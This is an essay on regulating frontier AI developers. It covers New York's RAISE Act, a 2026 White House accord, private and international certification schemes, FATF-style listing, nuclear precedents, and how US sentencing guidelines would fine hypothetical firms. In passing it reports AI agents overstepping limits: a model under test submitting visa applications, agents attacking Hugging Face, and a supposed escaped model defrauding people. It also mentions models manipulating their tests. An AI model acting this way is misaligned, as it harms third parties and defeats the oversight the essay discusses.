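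Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that Hochul negotiated, its thresholds and duties closely follow those in California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident after establishing that it happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers.

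The bill that New York's legislature originally passed also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. The amendments removed the prohibition and reduced the fines, leaving a law that is almost entirely about governance.

Neither law would cover Firm B, because both apply only above a compute threshold. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment but nothing to sell would also avoid the main duties, because those depend on revenue.

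### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

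1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls, all of which it could do before anyone has audited anything. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee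 meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines breaks a promise but not the law. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "they have to self-police". The accord leaves open the possibility that its four steps could later become law.

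The government can still apply pressure. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its first "action" came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

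The Trade Commission's involvement may matter more than the warning. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has punished firms for breaking their published privacy promises. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Commission could in principle bring a case under existing law. But the offence would be the false statement, and a developer that openly announced it no longer planned to hire an auditor would not have deceived anyone.

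### A standards body and a protection that firms can lose

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to establish safety standards. A formal standards body would also have some power over its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision, writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to it, so expulsion can put one out of business. An AI standards body would have similar power only if developers needed its approval for something valuable.

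In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that a government commission license several private bodies, each independent of the industry, to publish safety and security standards. Any developer could join one and undergo a yearly audit. In return it would get a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue it under tort law (the law on compensation for harm) over what its customers did with its models.

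The reasoning is that AI will be basic infrastructure, like electricity. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a crime that a customer used electricity to commit.

The sanction in this scheme is losing the protection. A private body could withdraw it from a developer that failed to meet the standards, and the protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored its members' failures.

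The strength of this sanction depends on how much the protection from lawsuits is worth to the developer. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a developer $50 million a year, and that it expects lawsuits over customers' misuse to cost an average of $200 million a year. Certification then saves it $150 million a year, and losing it would be a far larger penalty than a Californian fine. If the developer expects those lawsuits to cost only $10 million a year, it will not join. So the scheme works only where courts are fairly willing to hold developers liable for misuse.

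The safe harbour would not cover harm that a developer's own systems caused without a customer's involvement. Ball accepts that OpenAI could, and probably should, be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was roughly this kind of case. Certification would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the attack, although a private body might have withdrawn the certificate because the company's controls had failed.

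### Paper compliance, vague standards and size

A firm can write an excellent plan, hire an auditor and hold all the meetings without changing how it works. Outside audits are only a partial remedy, since an auditor may miss what a firm hides. A regulator can make empty compliance harder by asking for evidence that the controls have changed something, such as how many alerts staff opened or which releases the safety team delayed. If a safety team has reviewed forty releases and never delayed one, the company may be very careful, or the team may have no influence. The regulator would have good reason to interview the team's members, and legal protection for employees who speak up would make those interviews more useful.

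Vague standards are a serious problem if the penalties are heavy. Bullock and colleagues warned that an undefined term makes some companies do more than the law requires and leads others to break it by accident. They were discussing "frontier model", but "adequate controls" is no clearer. One good solution is to warn before punishing. British workplace safety inspectors can serve an improvement notice, which turns a vague standard into a precise order by telling an employer what is wrong and setting a date for fixing it. An employer that misses the date commits an offence. The drawback is that no firm is punished for its first failure, so a regulator would also need immediate penalties for hiding an incident or knowingly ignoring a plan.

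Many compliance costs are fixed, which favours large firms. If a safety team and an audit cost $20 million a year, they take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. A high spending trigger spares smaller companies this burden, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count among its main virtues. It also gives a company a reason to keep its spending just below the trigger, or to divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law can deal with subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have tests for whether separate companies are one business, and evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry.

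A standards body could favour large firms more directly if the leading developers wrote requirements that only they could meet. Licensing several competing bodies would reduce that danger, but developers could then look for the most lenient one. Much would depend on whether the government was willing to revoke a body's licence.

The hardest objection is that developers below the trigger might also come to pose serious risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that models well behind the frontier might eventually be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A separate law with a lower trigger might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan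 admit they have no very good answer, though they favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. They still want rules for the largest developers, whose systems would pose distinctive risks.

### From American law to international sanctions

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose domestic regulation and do not argue for sanctions on foreign developers. Ball saw no current path to global governance of AI because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Extending their argument to an international regime is therefore an inference. It is reasonable up to a point, because a stolen secret or an unsupervised swarm of agents in one country can harm people in another. A treaty could require its members to impose the same governance duties on every developer whose spending exceeds a set threshold, and to cut off chip supplies to any developer that persistently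 failed to meet those duties.

A spending trigger would be harder to apply across borders, because a billion dollars buys more research where salaries are lower and a military laboratory may publish no accounts.

Inspection is a bigger obstacle. To judge whether a company protects its algorithmic secrets, an inspector has to see how it does so, and under a treaty that inspector might work for the government most eager to steal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that even describing dangerous algorithms in a regulation could reveal secrets. An inspector who counts chips learns much less, so governments would probably accept foreign inspection of data centres long before inspection of research offices.

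Ball hoped that private certifiers would cross borders more easily than officials can, and that the United States could export its domestic system once it worked. A treaty could also leave the inspection of firms to their own governments and penalise governments that inspect badly.

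## The case for penalising a state's oversight

An international body that checked how well governments supervised their AI developers could penalise a negligent government before any developer had caused harm. Governments would still police the firms, which they are better placed to do because a national regulator can search an office, compel an engineer to give evidence and ask a court to imprison an executive. No international AI body is likely to receive such powers, so even a treaty that punished firms directly would need governments to carry out the punishments. A negligent government can also do more damage than a negligent firm, because other firms can move to its territory to escape stricter rules. International law already holds states to a standard of reasonable care over private actors under their control, but nobody regularly checks whether they meet it for AI.

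### Jurisdictional certification

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out this approach in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, which they call jurisdictions, and leave firms and individual models to national regulators.

The IAIO would write its standards together with those regulators and the companies. It would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would do all the licensing, inspection and punishment of developers. Trager and colleagues describe these regulators as a "firewall" between a company's secrets and international staff.

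As an illustration, they suggest that each state should have to run three kinds of licensing:

- **Models** trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell the regulator beforehand what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and someone would assess the risks.
- **Firms** that train models above a certain size. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had kept to earlier rules.
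- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to account for their chips and report customers who were training frontier models.

Many of these rules concern particular acts, but the state itself would be in breach if it failed to adopt or enforce them. A developer that trained a large model without a licence would break national law, but the state could keep its certificate by catching and punishing the developer. If the regulator missed five unlicensed training runs in a year, the IAIO would have good reason to withdraw the certificate.

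The sample limits for models and data centres are poorly matched. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 1,000 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A data centre just below the size limit could therefore train a model that needed a licence without having to report the customer. The developer would still be breaking the law, but the regulator would lose its best chance of finding out. A real standard would need a lower limit for data centres.

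Countries with few AI specialists could ask the IAIO to inspect firms for them, though the home state would still impose any penalty. Aviation has a precedent. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Inspection by an outsider would also be more convincing. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared it to a company that inspects lifts, and remarked that a notice saying the owner had done the inspection might inspire less confidence. This is a problem for certification, because the United States and China would be inspecting their own laboratories. The IAIO could test their regulators, but it would not normally inspect their leading laboratories itself.

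### Trade with uncertified states

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Its certificates would matter because national laws would restrict trade with states that lacked one. Members would refuse to import AI products, and other goods whose supply chains relied on AI, if the AI came from an uncertified state. They would also refuse to export advanced chips and other things needed to build AI to such a state.

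Aviation works in a similar way. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses each country's oversight against ICAO's standards and can bar the country's airlines from operating in the United States if that oversight falls short.

Punishing another country usually harms the punisher too, so each government would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that restrict trade with uncertified ones. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified state would then lose its own certificate. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

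The drawback is that the arrangement could unravel quickly. If a very large market left, every remaining member would have to stop trading with it or break the rules too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow, and the regime might survive only in its weaker, voluntary form.

Restricting chips would also be easier than banning products made with uncertified AI. Few companies make advanced chips, and customs officers can count them. They cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so the manufacturer could have run one on its own computers. A ban on buying AI services directly from uncertified states would be more realistic than a ban on every product that AI had helped to make.

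This also matters for trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security. Under the usual necessity test, a panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is available. Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions would probably pass if they were effective. The broad import ban looks weakest on effectiveness, since a rule that customs officers cannot apply contributes little to safety.

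Certification would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues left out military systems because private firms were leading the field and arms control would take longer to negotiate. National laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence or national security exist across its sample and that the rules that apply instead are often unpublished. A government could therefore earn a certificate for supervising its companies well while running its most dangerous training in a military laboratory.

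### The proposal since 2023

In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start the process and that governments would agree on the structure within six months. Governments held the summit at Bletchley Park in England that November but have not created an IAIO. Harack was still presenting the idea in March 2024, in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*.

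Parts of it have reappeared in other plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only developers who submit to national oversight should get the newest chips in large numbers. This keeps the export restriction but applies it to firms, so a careful company would not lose access to chips because its government had failed to oversee a careless one.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, would narrow the international rules much further. Binding rules would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that were also far more capable than earlier ones. They would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and states would decide everything else for themselves. Stauffacher models this on the common standards that governments agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis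 for the few banks whose collapse could endanger the whole system. He also thinks poorer countries will refuse any binding deal that does not give them better access to AI.

Researchers have begun to assess national oversight. In November 2026 a programme co-led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, published the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. The report uses public evidence to assess 24 countries against 22 indicators. The table gives the approximate share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for some of these indicators.

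| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | Two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | Two-thirds |
| Independent verification of compliance | Just over 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | A quarter |
| Limiting what AI systems may do once in use | A fifth |

A certifying body that required all six would turn away at least four-fifths of these countries. It would probably have to start with a few requirements, such as incident reporting, and add others as governments caught up. The World Internet Conference avoids the harder step of judging countries and tells readers not to treat the exercise as a judgment or ranking.

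It is also unclear which institution could judge a state's oversight. The United Nations held the first full session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026). Also in July 2026, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described its founding as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. The US government has pressed the G20 not to create new oversight bodies. If two rival organisations each began certifying their allies, a certificate would indicate a country's allegiance and very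 little about its laboratories.

### Wagman's proposal

In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already rates governments. Founded in 1989, it sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has 38 members, and regional bodies extend its reviews to almost every country.

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants to adapt this model for AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that AI resembles finance more than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop it on commercial equipment and compete across borders. Her plan starts with shared commitments on the risks that worry everyone. Governments would turn these into criteria based on results, since detailed technical instructions would soon be out of date. Independent panels drawn from governments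 and industry would assess both states and companies. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and those that did not would face rising costs.

In a second article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research into new AI, or models getting better at manipulating their tests. If those signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the approaching danger, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Neither would need to trust the other as long as cheating was likely enough to be noticed, and its consequences severe enough, that it wasn't worth the risk.

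The May article proposes judging states and companies on how well they govern AI, while the September article's plan depends mainly on whether a government stops particular work when an agreed signal appears. The duty to stop work is easier to explain to a rival. But a government can order a pause only if it can see what its developers are doing, so the September plan still needs much of the supervision in the May proposal.

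### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries study a country's laws, visit it and give it two sets of ratings. The first covers whether the country has the laws and institutions that the FATF's 40 recommendations call for (technical compliance). The second covers whether its system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes" (effectiveness).

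Poor ratings lead to a referral for closer review. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025), any one of four results is enough:

- ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations
- one of those two ratings on at least three of six especially important recommendations, which include record-keeping and reporting suspicious transactions
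- "low" or "moderate" effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them "low"
- "low" effectiveness on at least six outcomes

Suppose a country has excellent laws and satisfies 36 of the 40 recommendations, but its effectiveness is low on six outcomes. It would still face referral, because a good score on the recommendations cannot make up for a bad score on effectiveness. Governments often have this profile. The Basel Institute on Governance reports that effectiveness ratings are on average less than half as strong as ratings for technical compliance.

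The country then normally has a year to correct the problems. The FATF agrees an action plan with it, and senior politicians must commit to carrying out the plan. If the country doesn't make enough progress within the year, it goes on the grey list, officially the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". It typically stays there for two to five years, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway.

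Grey-listing is not formally a sanction. The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it discourages banks from cutting those customers off. Many banks and investors become more cautious anyway, though researchers disagree about how much this costs a country.

The FATF's black list is for high-risk countries, including those that do not cooperate enough on fixing serious weaknesses. The FATF asks its members to take extra care with transactions involving these countries and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures such as restrictions on financial dealings. It uses "countermeasure" more broadly than international law, where the term means an otherwise unlawful response to another state's breach.

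To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan and satisfy visiting assessors. Mauritius, listed in 2020, issued new guidance to accountants and financial firms, punished some breaches and set up a compulsory register of companies' real owners. Assessors approved the changes and it left in 2021. A country that leaves can be listed again, as Uganda was by 2020 after coming off in 2017.

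Three features of this process would transfer well to AI. Governments know the thresholds beforehand, and they get a private warning. A listed country also receives a finite plan, which makes it harder for a suspicious assessor to keep adding demands.

The effectiveness ratings would be much harder to copy. A financial assessor can look at prosecutions, confiscated money and reports of suspicious payments. An AI assessor would have much less evidence, since a country with no reported incidents may be very safe or may not be looking for them. Testing the regulator directly would partly solve this problem. Assessors could pick 200 advanced chips at random and ask the regulator to establish who was using them, or simulate a serious incident at a laboratory and time its response. A government could prepare for these tests, but much of the preparation would involve acquiring the abilities they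 measure.

### Nuclear rules for friends and enemies

The main objection to rating governments is that the judges will rate political systems instead. "Good oversight" could come to mean the kind that liberal democracies have, and a country might be excused because it was an ally. The history of nuclear controls gives this worry some support.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. Countries that export nuclear technology responded to the first test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later stopped its members from selling reactors and fuel to countries without full international inspection. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India. India promised to continue its moratorium on testing and to open more of its civilian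 reactors to inspectors, but it kept its weapons and did not open its military facilities.

The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, although Iran had not tested a weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006, and has been under UN sanctions ever since.

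George Perkovich, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, criticised this pattern in *"Democratic Bomb": Failed Strategy* (2006), two years before the Indian exemption. He argued that the Bush administration had come to treat the character of a government as the problem, so it worried about hostile governments having bombs and made allowances for friendly democracies. Other countries disagreed with Washington about which governments were good, which made them less willing to help enforce the rules.

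In *Outlier States* (2012), Robert Litwak of the Wilson Center argued that "rogue state", an American political label with no standing in international law, blurred whether Washington wanted a government to change its behaviour or to fall. He preferred to describe Iran and North Korea as outliers from international norms, because a government can return to a norm and stay in power. On his account, Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 partly because the United States had implicitly assured Muammar Gaddafi that it would then leave his government alone. Such assurances became much harder to believe after NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi in 2011.

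The comparison is less damning than it looks, because Iran and North Korea had accepted obligations under the NPT and then broken them, while India had never signed it. Pakistan is in some ways a better comparison. Like India, it stayed outside the NPT and tested weapons in 1998, but it asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. However, the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the United States could point to bad behaviour by Pakistan too. The United States also wanted India as a counterweight to China. The Indian exemption is therefore better evidence that powerful states bend rules for useful partners than that they penalise dictatorships as such. An AI certifier would face pressure to do both.

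### Independent regulators and China

A standard that seems neutral can also assume a particular political system. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which proposed the compute limits discussed earlier, would have each country create an AI regulator adequately independent of political decision-making. The regulator could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. In a democracy, this independence is supposed to prevent a minister from protecting a favoured firm.

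China is very unlikely to set up such a body. The Communist Party supervises the ministries and courts, and an agency that could close a national champion against the party's wishes would be a new kind of institution there. If certification required one, China would either refuse to take part, which would leave a major AI power outside the regime, or create a nominally independent agency, which would lead others to conclude that certificates mean little.

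The United States might fail as well. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be independent of the president, but President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, and its chairman now helps lead his AI task force. A strict rule on independence could therefore disqualify both leading AI countries.

A better standard would require competence and evidence that outsiders could check. China's civil nuclear industry is a partial precedent. Its regulators answer to the government and the party, yet IAEA inspectors have visited Chinese civilian facilities for decades. Central control can even help oversight. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions to protect local factories, and reporting improved when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city proud of its AI laboratory might shield it similarly.

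The drawback of dropping the demand for independence is that inspectors from Beijing, who can catch a provincial official hiding something, will not expose a project that Beijing itself wants to hide. The same is true of inspectors from Washington, though American journalists and courts make it harder to keep a project hidden for long. A certifier that accepted politically controlled regulators would therefore need more evidence from other sources, such as chip sales and reports from employees.

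### Criteria, results and equal review

Supporters of certification have three answers to the objection that assessments would be political. The first is to publish narrow criteria in advance. An assessor can check whether a regulator learned of a serious incident within three days, or could identify everyone using more than 1,000 advanced chips, without asking whether the country holds free elections.

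Narrow criteria have restrained favouritism in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Israel's air safety oversight in 2008 and India's in January 2014, even though Israel was a close ally and India had received its nuclear exemption only a few years earlier. Both later recovered their ratings. The criteria let American officials criticise how a friendly country supervised its airlines without criticising its government, and gave that country a list of things to fix. This is encouraging for AI, but the comparison is imperfect because lax AI supervision might give a country a strategic advantage over its rivals, which lax airline supervision does not.

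The second answer is to rate results, which lets each country choose its own institutions as long as they work. Where results are hard to observe, assessors would sometimes have to ask instead whether a regulator had enough staff or legal powers. Those questions involve more judgement, but the assessors could explain their reasons and let the country reply in public.

The remaining answer is to review all states equally. IAEA inspections under the NPT verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, and the countries with weapons have resisted the same treatment. All FATF members, by contrast, undergo evaluation. The FATF's grey list has still fallen hardest on poor countries, and at the start of 2025 more than half of the countries on it were in sub-Saharan Africa. Since October 2024 the FATF has given priority for review to high-income countries and to those with financial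 sectors above $10 billion. The least developed countries are normally exempt from priority review, and any that do face it get longer to improve.

An AI body could adopt the same principle by starting with the countries that have the most advanced chips. The United States and China would then be first, and a country with one small data centre could wait. Stauffacher similarly argues that the rules themselves should depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. He thinks this would make them acceptable to rival powers.

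### Listing the United States or China

Reviewing a great power is much easier than penalising one. In 2016 the FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant on transparency about who owns companies, and in 2019 they found China's system ineffective in several areas. Neither evaluation led to grey-listing. The FATF has grey-listed some large economies, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but its members decide by consensus, which protects a country with enough allies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. Ukraine repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, without success.

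An IAIO could use a different voting rule, excluding the accused state from the vote and deciding by a two-thirds majority. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states. The United States and China might refuse to join without reserved seats, but those seats would give them more influence over the judges.

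The penalty would not work even if the vote were fair. Suppose the IAIO withdrew America's certificate and its members had to stop buying American AI services. Companies worldwide rely on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so their governments would be under immense pressure to ignore the ban. Members could also withhold Taiwanese chips or Dutch chip-making machines from American firms, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Most members would probably leave the IAIO rather than carry out such a sanction.

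China is easier to penalise now because it still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers. But American export controls already exploit this, so a certifier would have little left to threaten unless the United States agreed to relax the controls when China's oversight improved. The threat will also weaken as Chinese chipmakers improve. If China were listed, it could turn to the organisation it has founded in Shanghai, and its openly published models would remain available to everyone.

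Neither the US nor China seems ready even to be rated by the other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) advises the two countries to limit their planned AI talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and to leave out export controls. That is sensible advice for a first meeting, but such an exchange falls far short of accepting a published rating with consequences.

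At present, then, no international body could list either country and enforce the penalty. Such a body might still persuade both to accept published reviews with no automatic penalty, as they already do in finance. A poor review would give legislators, insurers and foreign customers something specific to complain about. Penalties could be automatic only for states that refused a review altogether, since refusal is easy to establish.

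Certification would have more force in the places where a developer might go to avoid American or Chinese rules. Many countries that want large data centres depend on imported chips, and losing access to them would do serious harm. A regime limited to these countries could stop developers from moving abroad to escape supervision. It could do much less to improve supervision in the United States and China, which it could not penalise and where most of the leading laboratories are based.

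## The case for combining the two

A regulator could penalise a developer only for committing a prohibited act, and then consider how the developer is run when deciding how severe the penalty should be. Defining the prohibited acts gives developers fair notice and gives the regulator something definite to prove. A developer's governance helps to show how far it is to blame and how likely it is to do the same thing again.

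A combined system would also suit a treaty better than a pure governance test, because governments will be slow to admit foreign inspectors to research offices. Under the combined system, nobody examines a firm's internal controls until it has committed an offence. The firm then has a reason to open its files, because it needs evidence of sound controls to get a lower penalty.

### How American judges fine companies

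American federal courts have used this kind of method since 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a chapter of its guidelines manual, sets out the method. Judges must calculate the result, but since a 2005 Supreme Court ruling they have been free to depart from it.

The judge first calculates a base fine to reflect the offence. It is the largest of three amounts: the figure in a table that ranks offences by seriousness, the firm's gain, and any loss the firm caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An inflation adjustment by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the figures in the table on 1 November 2026. Offence level 36 now carries $100 million instead of $80 million, and the top level $200 million instead of $150 million. The old figures still apply to offences committed before that date.

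The judge then calculates a culpability score. Every firm starts with 5 points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Senior staff took part, condoned the offence or were wilfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, rising with the size of the firm |
| Similar misconduct within the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| The offence broke a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstructing the investigation | +3 |
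| An effective compliance programme | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Cooperation and acceptance, without self-reporting | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

A firm can earn only one of the last three reductions. The points for senior involvement rise with the firm's size, partly because the Commission regards misconduct by a large company's professional managers as a breach of trust.

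Finally, the judge multiplies the base fine by two numbers that depend on the score to get the minimum and maximum fine. The multipliers are 2 and 4 for a score of 10 or more, 1 and 2 for a score of 5, 0.4 and 0.8 for a score of 2, and 0.05 and 0.2 for a score of zero or less.

With a base fine of $100 million, a company with 6,000 employees whose chief executive knew about the offence scores 5 + 5 = 10, so its fine would be between $200 million and $400 million. A company whose junior staff broke the law despite an effective compliance programme scores 5 − 3 = 2, and would pay between $40 million and $80 million. If the second company had also reported itself, its score would be below zero and its fine between $5 million and $20 million. The same offence could therefore cost one firm eighty times as much as another.

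When choosing a figure within the range, the judge considers the harm the offence threatened as well as the harm it caused, including threats to human life and national security. This would be useful for AI, where the main complaint about a training run will often be the harm it could have caused. The judge also adds any profit from the offence that the firm would otherwise keep.

An effective programme, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission defines it, needs a board that understands it and a named senior executive who is responsible for it. Whoever runs it day to day must have enough resources and direct access to the board. The firm has to train its staff, audit its own compliance, let employees report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation, and discipline offenders. Much of this resembles what California and New York now ask of AI developers. Failing to prevent one offence does not by itself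 make a programme ineffective.

### Fining Firm A

Suppose an AI law adopted this formula and set a base fine of $100 million for a training run without approval. Firm A, the careful company that got tired of waiting, has 1,500 employees, and its head of research ordered the run. The firm starts with 5 points and gets 4 more because a senior manager was involved in a company of that size, for a total of 9.

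The guidelines would normally deny Firm A the 3-point credit for good governance because a senior manager took part in the offence. They make an exception if the firm's compliance staff report directly to the board, had no part in the offence and caught it before outsiders did or were likely to, and if the firm then promptly told the authorities. So the fine depends heavily on what happens after the run begins.

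| What happens next | Score | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A obstructs the investigation | 9 + 3 = 12 | $200–400 million |
| An inspector finds the run, and Firm A cooperates fully | 9 − 2 = 7 | $140–280 million |
| Firm A promptly reports itself | 9 − 5 = 4 | $80–160 million |
| Compliance staff catch the run, and Firm A promptly reports itself | 9 − 5 − 3 = 1 | $20–40 million |

The formula is a better way to treat Firm A than either approach alone. An act-based penalty would not account for its good record, while under a governance test it might escape sanction because its paperwork was excellent. Under the formula, Firm A gets credit for its controls only if they were effective against its own head of research.

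Such fines would require two changes to American law. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a court can usually fine a company no more than $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. The fine for a training run that caused no loss and earned nothing would be capped at $500,000, whatever amount the formula produced. Legislators would have to set a much higher maximum and rank unapproved training close to the top of the table, since $100 million is the figure for the third-highest level.

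The formula also leaves out many offences. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025 but used the formula for only 36. Environmental crimes were the most common, and judges set those fines on general principles. Releasing a pollutant without a permit is probably the closest existing crime to training a model without approval, so an AI law would have to adopt the formula explicitly.

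A discount should apply only to the fine. Firm A should have to stop the run and give up the model even if its compliance department is the best in the industry. Otherwise, $20 million might seem a low price for a model that could earn billions.

### Firm B and the missing offence

Firm B, which leaves thousands of agents unmonitored, would pay nothing because it has committed no offence, so there is no base fine to multiply. The guidelines require judges to put a company with at least 50 employees on probation if it has no effective compliance programme, and judges can order it to create one, but only after a conviction. If a case can begin only after a prohibited act, the worst-run firm in the market may escape attention until it causes a disaster.

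One fix is to make serious governance failures offences too, with a smaller base fine. Suppose the base fine for leaving agents unmonitored were $20 million. Firm B would start with 5 points and face a fine of $20 million to $40 million. If it also had 1,500 employees and its executives had been wilfully ignorant, it would have 9 points and face a fine of $36 million to $72 million.

Wilful ignorance might be hard to prove, though. Under the guidelines it means failing to investigate despite knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person to do so. Firm B has no reporting channel, so its executives may know very little. A firm could therefore reduce its fine by keeping bad news from its executives. To prevent this, the law should make the lack of a reporting channel an offence in itself.

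Combining the two also carries some risk of punishing the same failure twice, once as the offence and again as evidence of blame. The American formula largely avoids this because the lack of a programme adds no points. The firm just doesn't earn the discount, although the judge may consider the failure when choosing a fine within the range.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already mixes the two approaches. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. Missing that deadline is a specific breach that is fairly easy to prove. Training above the threshold is legal and needs no approval.

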